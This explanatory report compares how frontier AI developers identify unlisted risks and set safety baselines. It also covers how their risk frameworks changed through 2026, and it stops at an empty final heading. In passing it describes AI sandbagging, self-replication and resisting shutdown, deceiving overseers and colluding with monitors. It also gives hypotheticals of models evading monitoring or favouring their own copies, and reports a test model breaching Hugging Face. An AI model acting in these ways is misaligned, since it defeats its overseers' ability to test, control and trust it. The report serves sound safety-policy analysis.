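# How frontier AI developers look for risks they have not yet named, and how they set safety baselines

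## What counts as an unknown risk in a frontier AI framework?

A frontier AI risk framework is a policy that sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models will identify, measure and limit the severe risks those models create. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025 twelve companies had published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies. The frameworks are similar in design, though their names differ: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company draws up a short list of dangers, and most of what it promises to do depends on that list. Biological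 weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research appear most often.

Developers deliberately keep these lists short. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives four features of a risk that belongs in a framework: the model adds to the danger from existing tools, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies handle lesser harms through their ordinary safety work.

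### From a danger to a safeguard

Work on a listed danger starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a specific harm, including who acts, what they lack, and what the AI model supplies. The Forum recommends that analysts both work back from a catastrophe to the abilities it would take and work forward from what AI models can do to possible harms. The company then derives a capability threshold from the threat model, a described level of ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that keep the ability from causing the harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, and protecting the model from theft.

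An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold at which safeguards apply. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers therefore use prompts, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. The company still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may find a better method later.

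OpenAI's approach to cyberattacks shows how a threat model leads to thresholds and then to safeguards. The threat model includes lone attackers who use a model to break into military or industrial systems, and a misaligned model (one that pursues ends its developer did not intend) that does the damage by itself. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. High capability calls for safeguards before release, and Critical capability also calls for them during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

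OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company took its model GPT-6 Astra through all of this in 2026. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that the answers might have leaked into its training data, so they built a new test from twenty recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did much better on this test than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found flaws that nobody had reported. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The safeguards included further training to refuse harmful requests, automatic monitors that stop unauthorised actions, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). In November it released GPT-6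 Cyber, also rated Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

"Safety baseline" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a minimum condition that must hold before a company may develop a model further or deploy it. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed deployment only of models whose risk score was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The phrase can also mean the tools, people or models against which a company measures added risk. OpenAI, for example, compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has only the tools available in 2021.

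### A danger with no threat model

If nobody at the company has written down a danger, there is no threat model for it, so the testers do not know which ability to look for. They build no test for it, and there is no threshold for the model to cross. The company then releases the model with a clean report on cyberattacks, biology and AI research, which may be accurate but does not cover the unlisted danger.

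OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability exclude risks that no one has thought of. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path to the harm. It must also be measurable, severe, new relative to older tools, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A danger that no one has thought of might be as severe as those OpenAI tracks, but no one has traced a path to it and no one can measure it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy that the company wrote to meet legal requirements, also limits its definition of risk to "foreseeable and material" risks. Google DeepMind likewise derives its thresholds from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm.

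A list of capabilities can still cover harms that its writers did not have in mind. A model able to cause an unlisted catastrophe would quite likely also be good at hacking or AI research, and would cross one of the existing thresholds first. Safeguards can also catch more than they were designed for. A monitor that OpenAI built to catch unauthorised cyber activity, for example, might also detect an unlisted harm. OpenAI had roughly this in mind in 2023, when it described its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for catastrophe. But it claimed this only for scenarios it "could reasonably envision", called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive", and promised a separate process to look for "unknown unknowns". Capability thresholds also don't help with harms that require no unusual ability, which include some of the cases below.

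Few companies have committed to searching for risks they haven't already listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company that searches diligently but doesn't say so in its framework could still score near zero.

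### Four ways for a risk to be unknown

A risk is unknown to a company's framework if the company had not named it by the time it tested a given model, even if researchers already knew about it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers start with published catalogues of AI risks and drop an entry only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Companies' actual lists are much narrower than these catalogues, and they differ. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation, while Meta lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The term "unknown risk" covers four rather different things.

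An unknown risk can be a type of harm that a developer's framework doesn't list. Suppose a company tests a model for weapons, hacking and automated AI research, finds nothing alarming, and releases it. Thousands of pension funds then adopt it for advice. Because the copies reason alike, they all recommend selling the same government bonds within the same hour, and the market seizes up. This harm involved no attack and no skill beyond ordinary financial analysis, and the company had no risk category that covered it.

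An unknown risk can be a new path to a harm the developer has already listed. Suppose the threat model for biological weapons assumes that novices fail in the laboratory because written advice cannot teach manual skill, so the evaluation consists of written questions. The developer then adds live video so that the model can watch a user cook or repair a bicycle and correct mistakes as they happen. With that feature, the assumption behind the evaluation no longer holds. Campos and colleagues give a more realistic example. Evaluators may assume that a model's dangerous knowledge comes from its training, but a model that can take in very long documents can also acquire knowledge while in use. In such cases the developer needs to redo the risk assessment, even though the harm is the same.

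A listed capability can arrive earlier or stronger than expected. Suppose a company lists automated AI research, expects a model to reach the threshold in late 2028, and schedules work on the safeguards for that spring. If a model still in training crosses the threshold in 2027, the safeguards will not be ready. This case fits the definition of an unknown risk least well, because the danger already had a name, a threat model and a test, and only the date was unknown.

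Something close to this happened with Astra. In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before any model got there. Its guideline for a Critical cyber model was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. By August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The threshold worked as a warning, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, but it seems not to have finished the new rules in time, as it had expected to.

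An unknown risk can be an unexpected behaviour of the model itself. Suppose hospitals use a model to buy supplies, and it begins to favour sellers whose own sales agents run on the same model. No user asked for this and no one trained the model to do it. After a year, the only independent maker of a common anaesthetic has closed. A capability test would not flag this behaviour, because choosing a supplier is an ordinary ability. The risk comes from what the model tends to do when it has a choice, which researchers call its propensity. A threshold based only on what a model can do will miss that, however careful the testing.

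These four kinds of unknown risk can overlap. The hospital case could also count as an unlisted type of harm, and a strange behaviour may turn out to be a new path to a widely feared harm. Sorting them is still useful because each kind calls for different work. A wider range of outside experts might have thought of the bond market. Rechecking old assumptions whenever a product gains a feature would have caught the video problem. Risks that arrive early call for better forecasts and for safeguards built before they are needed. Finding strange behaviour requires watching the model in realistic use, which may still miss it.

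### Named, but nobody was watching

A risk that a company has listed but failed to monitor is still a known risk. Suppose a framework lists the risk that a model copies itself to outside computers, and the company has a threat model, a threshold and a test for it. An engineer switches off the activity logs on one cluster to save money, a model running there copies itself out, and nobody notices for nine days. The company had foreseen this event in some detail, even if newspapers call it unforeseen. Working logs would have helped, but more imaginative testing would not have, because the danger was already on the list.

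Real cases are often less clear, because a company can name a danger and still decide, with reasons, not to test for it before release. Persuasion is the clearest example. In 2023 OpenAI tracked it on a four-level scale, whose top level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm but that it would keep studying the subject and investigating misuse. Harmful manipulation then reappeared as one of four risk categories in the Frontier Governance Framework, but without the tiers that the other three have. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit such risks better than evaluation before it. Whether or not that is right, if a manipulation campaign built on an OpenAI model did great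 damage, the company could not call it an unknown risk. The dispute would be over whether OpenAI was right to rely on monitoring after release and whether it was actually doing that monitoring.

### Why not wait for the accident?

Other industries discovered many of their unlisted dangers through accidents. After an airliner crashes, investigators recover the wreckage and the regulator changes a rule for the rest of the fleet. Over decades, this produces a record reliable enough to use in calculations. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from how often components have failed. Campos and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

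Learning from accidents works in aviation because the rest of the fleet survives a crash and the next aircraft resembles the last. Stelling and colleagues doubt that either condition holds for frontier AI. Some of the harms in question, such as an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control over autonomous systems, could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to apply the lesson. Capabilities can also improve quickly and unpredictably, so the lesson from one model may not fit its successor. An advanced model might also hide its capabilities during tests, so investigators would not see the warning signs they rely on. The problem is worst for the risks that frameworks are meant to cover, because irreversibility is one of the criteria companies use to select them. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

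Developers can still learn from accidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that, since an incident in July 2026, the company has strengthened its safeguards for training, testing and deployment, and now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. OpenAI could recover from that incident, but no one can promise that the next surprise will also be recoverable. Judging that in advance requires a threat model, which developers do not have for a danger they have not yet named.

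## How did OpenAI plan to look for "unknown unknowns", and what replaced the plan?

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the beta version of 18 December 2023, covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI also promised to "continually run a process" to identify risks missing from that list. Aleksander Madry, who then led the company's Preparedness team, described these in a statement to the US Senate as "risks that we might not yet realize we should be tracking". The second version of the framework, published sixteen months after the first, did not include the plan to look for them.

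### How a new danger would have joined the list

The Preparedness team was responsible for watching for new categories of risk and arguing for their inclusion. OpenAI expected to learn of them from outside research and from the ways people misused its models. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry also argued that clever people thinking in a room would never come up with some unknown unknowns, and that the company would notice them only once the public had the model. He is probably right about many kinds of misuse, because millions of users will try things that no tester would. But outside research, misuse reports and public use reveal a danger only after it has appeared somewhere. OpenAI planned to use red teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its weaknesses, when it updated its risk ratings, but it did not say that red teamers would look for risks that were not already on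 its list.

Suppose that in 2024 a member of the Preparedness team had noticed customers letting a model run their electricity trading, and worried about blackouts. She would have written a case for a new category, with the proposed wording, the evidence for and against it, and what separated a low risk from a critical one. The case would have gone into a monthly report for the Safety Advisory Group (a panel of staff from across the company), the company's leadership and the board. The advisory group would have judged the merits, and its chair would have sent the case to the chief executive with a draft of the next steps. The chief executive or a delegate would have made the decision, which the board could have reversed. Any other team could have made a case in the same way, and the Preparedness team could have asked for a fast track if the danger was growing quickly.

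The advisory group had little power, since leadership appointed its members and could decide without it. Still, a named team had the duty to look for unknown unknowns, and the board was supposed to hear from that team every month, even when it had found nothing. Outsiders could not check this, because OpenAI promised to show the reports only to its staff and board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the scheme relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit.

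### A risk rating for the unknown

OpenAI also published a sample scorecard in 2023 that rated each category of risk before and after safeguards. It rated "Unknown Unknowns" low in both cases. OpenAI marked all the ratings as purely illustrative, but the category's inclusion suggests that the company meant to rate unknown risks along with the others, and it is hard to see how it could have done so.

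OpenAI sketched the tests behind each rating for the four named categories. In one, security professionals look for bugs with and without the model's help. In another, a model tries to buy server space by itself. OpenAI sketched no test for unknown unknowns and did not say what would earn them a high rating. This omission could have mattered a great deal, because the company had promised not to release a model that still rated high after safeguards. A "low" rating meant that a category was not yet a significant problem, which nobody can know about dangers they have not identified.

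A rating could be meaningful if it described how thorough the search was rather than how great the danger was. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. OpenAI could do something similar with two teams of testers working independently. Suppose one team finds 20 strange behaviours in a model, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25, and the teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain. If only three behaviours were on both lists, the estimate would be 100, with 68 still to find.

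This method assumes that the teams work independently and that every behaviour is equally easy to find. Testers with the same training tend to miss the same things, which makes the estimate too low. The count also doesn't measure how bad the missing behaviours are, and one of the last two could be catastrophic. So a low rating might fairly describe how much the testers think they have missed, even if what remains is dangerous.

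### The five criteria of 2025

OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It dropped the "Unknown unknowns" heading, the sample rating and the duty to argue for new categories. A change log lists twelve key changes, but these removals are not among them. The new decision-making rules assign tasks to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and a board committee, but none of those tasks is to look for unlisted risks.

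Version 2 also introduced the five criteria for tracking a capability. As an example of how they apply, suppose an engineer notices that copies of a model working on separate programming jobs have started leaving notes for one another in shared code. Later copies read the notes and change how they work. Nobody asked for this, and most of the notes look harmless.

| Criterion | What OpenAI must be able to show | The notes in the code |
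|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to a severe harm | Nobody can trace one yet |
| Measurable | A test of capability that closely tracks the potential for that harm | Testers can count the notes, but do not know which ones would matter |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Unknown without a path |
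| Net new | An outcome that the same people could not achieve at that scale or cost with earlier tools, such as those of 2021 | The behaviour looks new, but nobody can name the outcome |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody has a feasible way to remedy | Unknown without an outcome |

All five criteria concern an outcome, so a team that does not know where a behaviour leads cannot show that it meets any of them. The notes might be a harmless way to save effort, or the copies might be using them to warn one another about monitoring. Somebody would have to study the notes to find out, but the "plausible" criterion requires the result of that study before OpenAI starts tracking the risk. The "measurable" criterion is stricter still, because even an engineer who had worked out exactly how the notes could lead to disaster would also need a test that closely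 followed the risk. Counting the notes would not be enough, because the number of notes may not reflect the danger.

### Research categories

OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It named five:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a major cyberattack, without human direction.
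- Sandbagging means performing differently in safety tests than in real use, for example by underperforming on purpose, so that the results mislead the testers.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it, and planting weaknesses in safety code.
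- Nuclear and radiological capability is the ability to help someone create such a threat. OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons because much of the necessary information is classified.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for each of these categories, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It sets no thresholds for them, and its commitment to publish evaluation results with major releases covers only the tracked categories. OpenAI has, however, considered how to act on a risk it cannot measure well. If testers suspect a model of sandbagging and cannot overcome it, they can use a conservative estimate of the highest score the model might have reached.

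The notes in the code might belong under "undermining safeguards" if the copies were using them to evade monitors. Otherwise someone would have to propose a sixth category. OpenAI has extended its list since 2023, when neither sandbagging nor undermining safeguards had its own category and the company placed tests for deception under persuasion. But AI safety researchers had been writing about both for years, so OpenAI could add them without searching for unknown risks.

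OpenAI can also add new risks through its general risk assessment, which draws on its own research, outside experts and the US government. The company promises to review its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and to review the whole framework at least once a year. Dangers that someone brings to its attention can therefore still be added, but in 2023 a team also had the specific job of searching for unknown ones.

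### Was the plan worth keeping?

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI defended the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The company was releasing models more often, and each covered release requires another round of tests in every tracked category. Staff can manage that for three categories with mature tests, but they cannot write a test for an open-ended category like "anything else".

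At least one of OpenAI's critics also welcomed the omission. In April 2025, a commentator on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, reviewed the new text in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The commentator called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety" but wrote of the missing item, "good, that never made sense and OpenAI ignored it".

This seems right about the scorecard, but a company can stop rating unknown risks and still look for them. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI ignored the duty to look, because the commentator offered no evidence and any monthly reports were internal. If it did, deleting the duty made the framework a more accurate description of OpenAI's practice without making anyone safer. The same post calls OpenAI's looser new wording on outside evaluation "weaker but more honest", which would also fit this change.

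The new criteria also give OpenAI little commercial reason to turn a vague worry into a measurable risk. The company has to test for a danger, prepare safeguards and perhaps delay a release only once it has studied the danger well enough for it to meet all five criteria. OpenAI also no longer has a team whose written duties include arguing for this work. The research categories help somewhat, since the company has promised to work on tests for them, but they cover only worries that already have a name.

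### Persuasion leaves and returns

The history of persuasion as a risk category shows how much the list depends on what a company counts as severe. In 2023 OpenAI gave a high rating to any model whose content could match the influence of a "country-wide change agent", which it thought could dramatically affect elections. It sketched tests in which a model acted as a digital friend over long conversations, wrote charity appeals, or tried to persuade OpenAI's own employees to copy a model's weights (the numbers in a trained model) to a new location. In OpenAI's example of how the whole framework would operate, a new model rates high on persuasion, so the company tightens security in case foreign disinformation groups try to steal it, and holds back its release until safeguards bring the rating down to medium.

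When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in 2025, it did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It had already sketched tests, so "measurable" was probably not the main obstacle. The company pointed to its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths and dollars. The harm from a manipulated election is hard to count in either. OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need solutions from society as a whole, and cited its support for state bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content as examples of its own contribution. It did not make persuasion a research category either, although it had created those for capabilities that fall short of the criteria.

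Mowshowitz called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he accepted that society has to deal with moderately persuasive models. But he argued that society could not cope with a model able to make almost anyone act against their own interest, and that a company should track such risks "long before they become problems". The LessWrong commentator agreed with removing persuasion but was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. The two may disagree less than it seems, because the 2023 category combined two rather different dangers. It covered models that shift many voters' opinions slightly, which is largely a problem for society, and models that talk an engineer into switching off their monitoring, which is a problem for OpenAI that laws on labelling content won't help with.

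OpenAI (2026) restored persuasion as a risk category, now called "harmful manipulation", on 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet new rules in California and the European Union. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI probably restored it more because of the law than because of a change of mind, since it set no risk tiers for the category and still called the Preparedness Framework, which omits persuasion, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer policy also defines severe harm differently, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

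### The rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, partly because of Astra and partly because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), nobody had been monitoring that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." The company planned to involve outside organisations in the revision.

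It is not clear who at OpenAI is now responsible for looking for unknown unknowns. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both the Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. Neither side disputes that OpenAI has divided responsibility by subject, and the three subjects the spokesperson named are the three tracked categories. The head of safety may well be responsible for other risks, but the spokesperson did not mention this.

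OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by mid-November 2026, so it is too early to know how it will treat unlisted risks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September under the existing Preparedness Framework. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was working on a framework to codify its new practices, which may or may not be the same document.

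Those practices centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Full safety cases are a goal. OpenAI concedes that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By 18 November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

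Safety cases could help with unknown risks because they shift the burden of proof. Under the five criteria, the engineer who found the notes in the code has to show that they could be dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the company to show that the model is safe, so the engineer can object that nobody has explained the notes. How much this helps depends on what the company has to argue. Version 2 asks for safeguards against "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm, and a safety case written to that standard could leave the notes out. A better safety case would include safeguards that work without a list of dangers. For example, OpenAI now favours training its frontier models with no live internet access. If that barrier holds, a model in training cannot attack anything online, including targets nobody had thought of.

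OpenAI has since proposed a trigger for safeguards that does not require anyone to name a danger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on thresholds for a model's general ability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, even if its tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons had found nothing. The developer would still have to decide what the safeguards should protect against.

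## What do developers and the law now promise about finding new risks?

After OpenAI dropped its duty to look for unknown unknowns, it was in much the same position as its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no company that had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Since then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks, and OpenAI has added a second one. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines for breaking it. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice.

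### How the promises scored in 2025

The study, by researchers at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, covered all twelve published frameworks. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A company scored 0% on a criterion its framework never mentioned and 10% on one it barely acknowledged. More detail raised the score to 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

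The median company scored 18% overall, with Cohere lowest at 8% and Anthropic highest at 34%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, with OpenAI highest at 32%. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on finding unknown risks. Amazon and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, received a little credit for indicating that red teaming might reveal new risks. NVIDIA received some credit for writing that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the three said that it intended to look for risks nobody had identified.

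A company that copied the best promise any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 51% overall, almost three times the median. It would still have scored no more than 10% on unknown risks, because no company scored higher. Stelling and colleagues also gave all twelve companies 10% or less for using red-teaming results to update their models of how harm could occur.

### What the scores leave out

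These numbers measure written promises, and practice can be better or worse. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it, because the researchers could not tell whether the company still did it. xAI, by contrast, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores also reflect little about the quality of the work, so a company could score well by promising an annual search for new risks even if it assigned the search to two junior employees for an afternoon.

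SaferAI was also applying its own standard, since the criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom helped write the study. The researchers call the standard aspirational because it holds a young industry to practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall with 24%. That is a conflict of interest, but it can hardly have affected the finding on unknown risks, where G42 scored about as badly as everyone else.

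A more serious problem is that Stelling and colleagues credited some relevant promises under other headings. NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams about early warning signs of risk, and xAI may survey its employees about important future developments in AI. Both are easy ways to hear about a danger that is not on the list, but the researchers counted them mainly as evidence of a company's risk culture. Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes. The researchers credited these under monitoring after release, where Meta scored 50% for its process and 75% for its plan to act on the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), an advocacy group's comparison of the same kind of documents, listed the workshops under the identification of unknown risks. They seem to fit better there, which makes Meta's score of 10% or less look too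 harsh.

Several of the texts have also changed, and a specific warning makes it easier to see how the newer versions would apply. Suppose a central bank economist writes to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI to warn that pension funds taking advice from the same model could set off a bond-market crash, as in the earlier example.

### Anthropic: a published reason for each choice

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, has four capability thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers sabotage by misaligned AI systems that people rely on in sensitive work, and the fourth covers the automation of research. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report must cover at least the threat models behind these thresholds and state the criteria the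 company used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess.

The economist's letter would probably go to the internal experts who draft the next Risk Report. They could analyse her warning in the report without a policy change, because the four thresholds are only a minimum. To give the danger its own threshold, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, would have to propose the change. The board would then decide after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

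Anthropic sets no standard of evidence for adding a risk category and no timetable for reconsidering the list. It issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the first of them a complete rewrite. The four later updates added no new risk categories. They redefined the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and adjusted the rules on reporting and outside review.

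The 2025 study scored version 2.2, from before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic would probably score higher now for justifying what it leaves out, because it must publish its criteria. Its score for unknown risks should change little, because a company can explain how it chose among familiar dangers without having looked for others. Still, outsiders can use the published criteria to challenge omissions. If the criteria would clearly include the bond-market danger and the Risk Report omits it, the economist can point that out.

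Anthropic plans to do more about unexpected behaviour by its own models. It intends to log all critical AI-development work inside the company and have AI search the logs for problems, including concerning behaviour by AI systems. It also plans to assess systematically how its model Claude tends to behave. Either measure could reveal something nobody had listed. Anthropic ties both to the threshold for automated research. It describes such plans more fully in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments.

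Outside reviewers might also notice a danger that Anthropic left out, and Anthropic would let them publish their criticisms. But Anthropic requires an outside review only when the Trust asks for one or when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold.

Anthropic's four thresholds do not include cyberattacks. The company covers those in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet SB 53 and which also covers weapons, sabotage and loss of control. As with OpenAI, readers must therefore consult two documents to learn what the company looks for.

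### Google DeepMind: acceptable unless listed

Google DeepMind comes closer to promising a search for new risks in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. The company says it will consider a wide range of risks in its research, including risks from what its models tend to do, and "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains", but it does not describe how. The Future of Life Institute recorded nearly the same sentence in the September 2025 version, so the low score from that year probably still stands.

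Google DeepMind uses its "early warning evaluations" to test for specific threats it has already identified and to judge how close a model is to a named level of capability. The Future of Life Institute credited these evaluations with detecting novel risks as well as listed ones, but the current text doesn't support this.

The rule for accepting risk matters more. If a model reaches none of the named levels, Google DeepMind will deem its risk acceptable for further development and release, because the model should lack the abilities needed for a severe scenario. This is reasonable for dangers that require rare skill, which the named levels may detect indirectly, but it fails for the pension funds because giving financial advice takes no dangerous skill. The company could keep assessing other risk domains and learn of the economist's worry, and the model would still pass under this rule until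 someone wrote a new level.

In April, Google DeepMind made it easier to write new levels into its framework. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. It added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear at a lower level of ability. So far these cover weapons of mass destruction, and AI research together with misalignment, but the company may add others as its threat modelling develops. The framework could therefore come to include a danger that looks serious but not yet catastrophic.

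It is less clear who would decide. Under the 2025 text, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" reviewed changes to the framework. Based on that phrase, Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 10% for oversight outside the board. The April version has a new section on governance. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the commentator frontierrisk considers this section thin and dependent on internal judgment. The company updates the framework at least once a year, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). It has published four versions in about two years.

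### Meta: workshops without a calendar

Of the four companies, Meta has the clearest method for finding new types of harm. Under its July 2025 framework, it invites experts to workshops to think of new catastrophic outcomes, or new ways to reach those it already lists. If they identify any, Meta designs new tests. Stelling and colleagues note that the company allows for "entirely new risk domains". At the time, its list of risk domains covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

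Meta's promise is loose, however. It does not fix how often the workshops take place and reserves the right to vary their format. Stelling and colleagues also found that Meta starts revising its assessment in response to a new risk only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish. By then the danger is close. A model that could complete nine of ten steps would not trigger a revision, although a company would want to start building safeguards at that point.

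Meta might invite the economist to a workshop, agree with everything she said, and still leave out her warning. Like OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, Meta requires that a harm be plausible, catastrophic, new relative to existing tools, and irreparable. Governments and central banks have often stopped market panics by buying bonds, so Meta could fairly argue that the harm to pensioners, even if large and lasting, was not irreparable.

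### OpenAI: a yearly review led by lawyers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with its five criteria, remains in force while the company rewrites it. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has a separate procedure for changes. The Safety Advisory Group, the executive leadership or five named senior officers, including the head of Preparedness and the general counsel, may propose a change. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Important changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company, and OpenAI must publish these changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

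OpenAI must also assess the whole framework at least every twelve months. Its lawyers consider changes in the law, model capabilities and safeguards, along with incidents elsewhere in the industry and new standards. Fewer people can propose a new risk category than under the 2023 plan, which let any team argue for one. An employee who sees something strange can still report it as a possible safety incident, but no one on the list is assigned to search for new risks.

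This framework is more open than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, because a danger does not have to be measurable to be included. Harmful manipulation, for example, was included without any risk tiers. The evidence for a new danger can come from internal research, outside experts, monitoring after release or investigations of incidents. A well-argued letter from a central bank warning of a bond-market crash could count. OpenAI would then need a fifth category, since such a crash is not a cyberattack, a weapon, manipulation or a loss of control in the framework's sense.

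OpenAI designs its evaluations around the specific threats it has already identified, and uses expert red teaming as further evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The published text is a summary of a longer document that the EU requires, which may describe a search for unknown risks. Based on the public evidence, the new framework adds a timetable and a list of responsible people, but gives little reason to revise OpenAI's 2025 score for finding unknown risks.

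### The European Code's duty to look further

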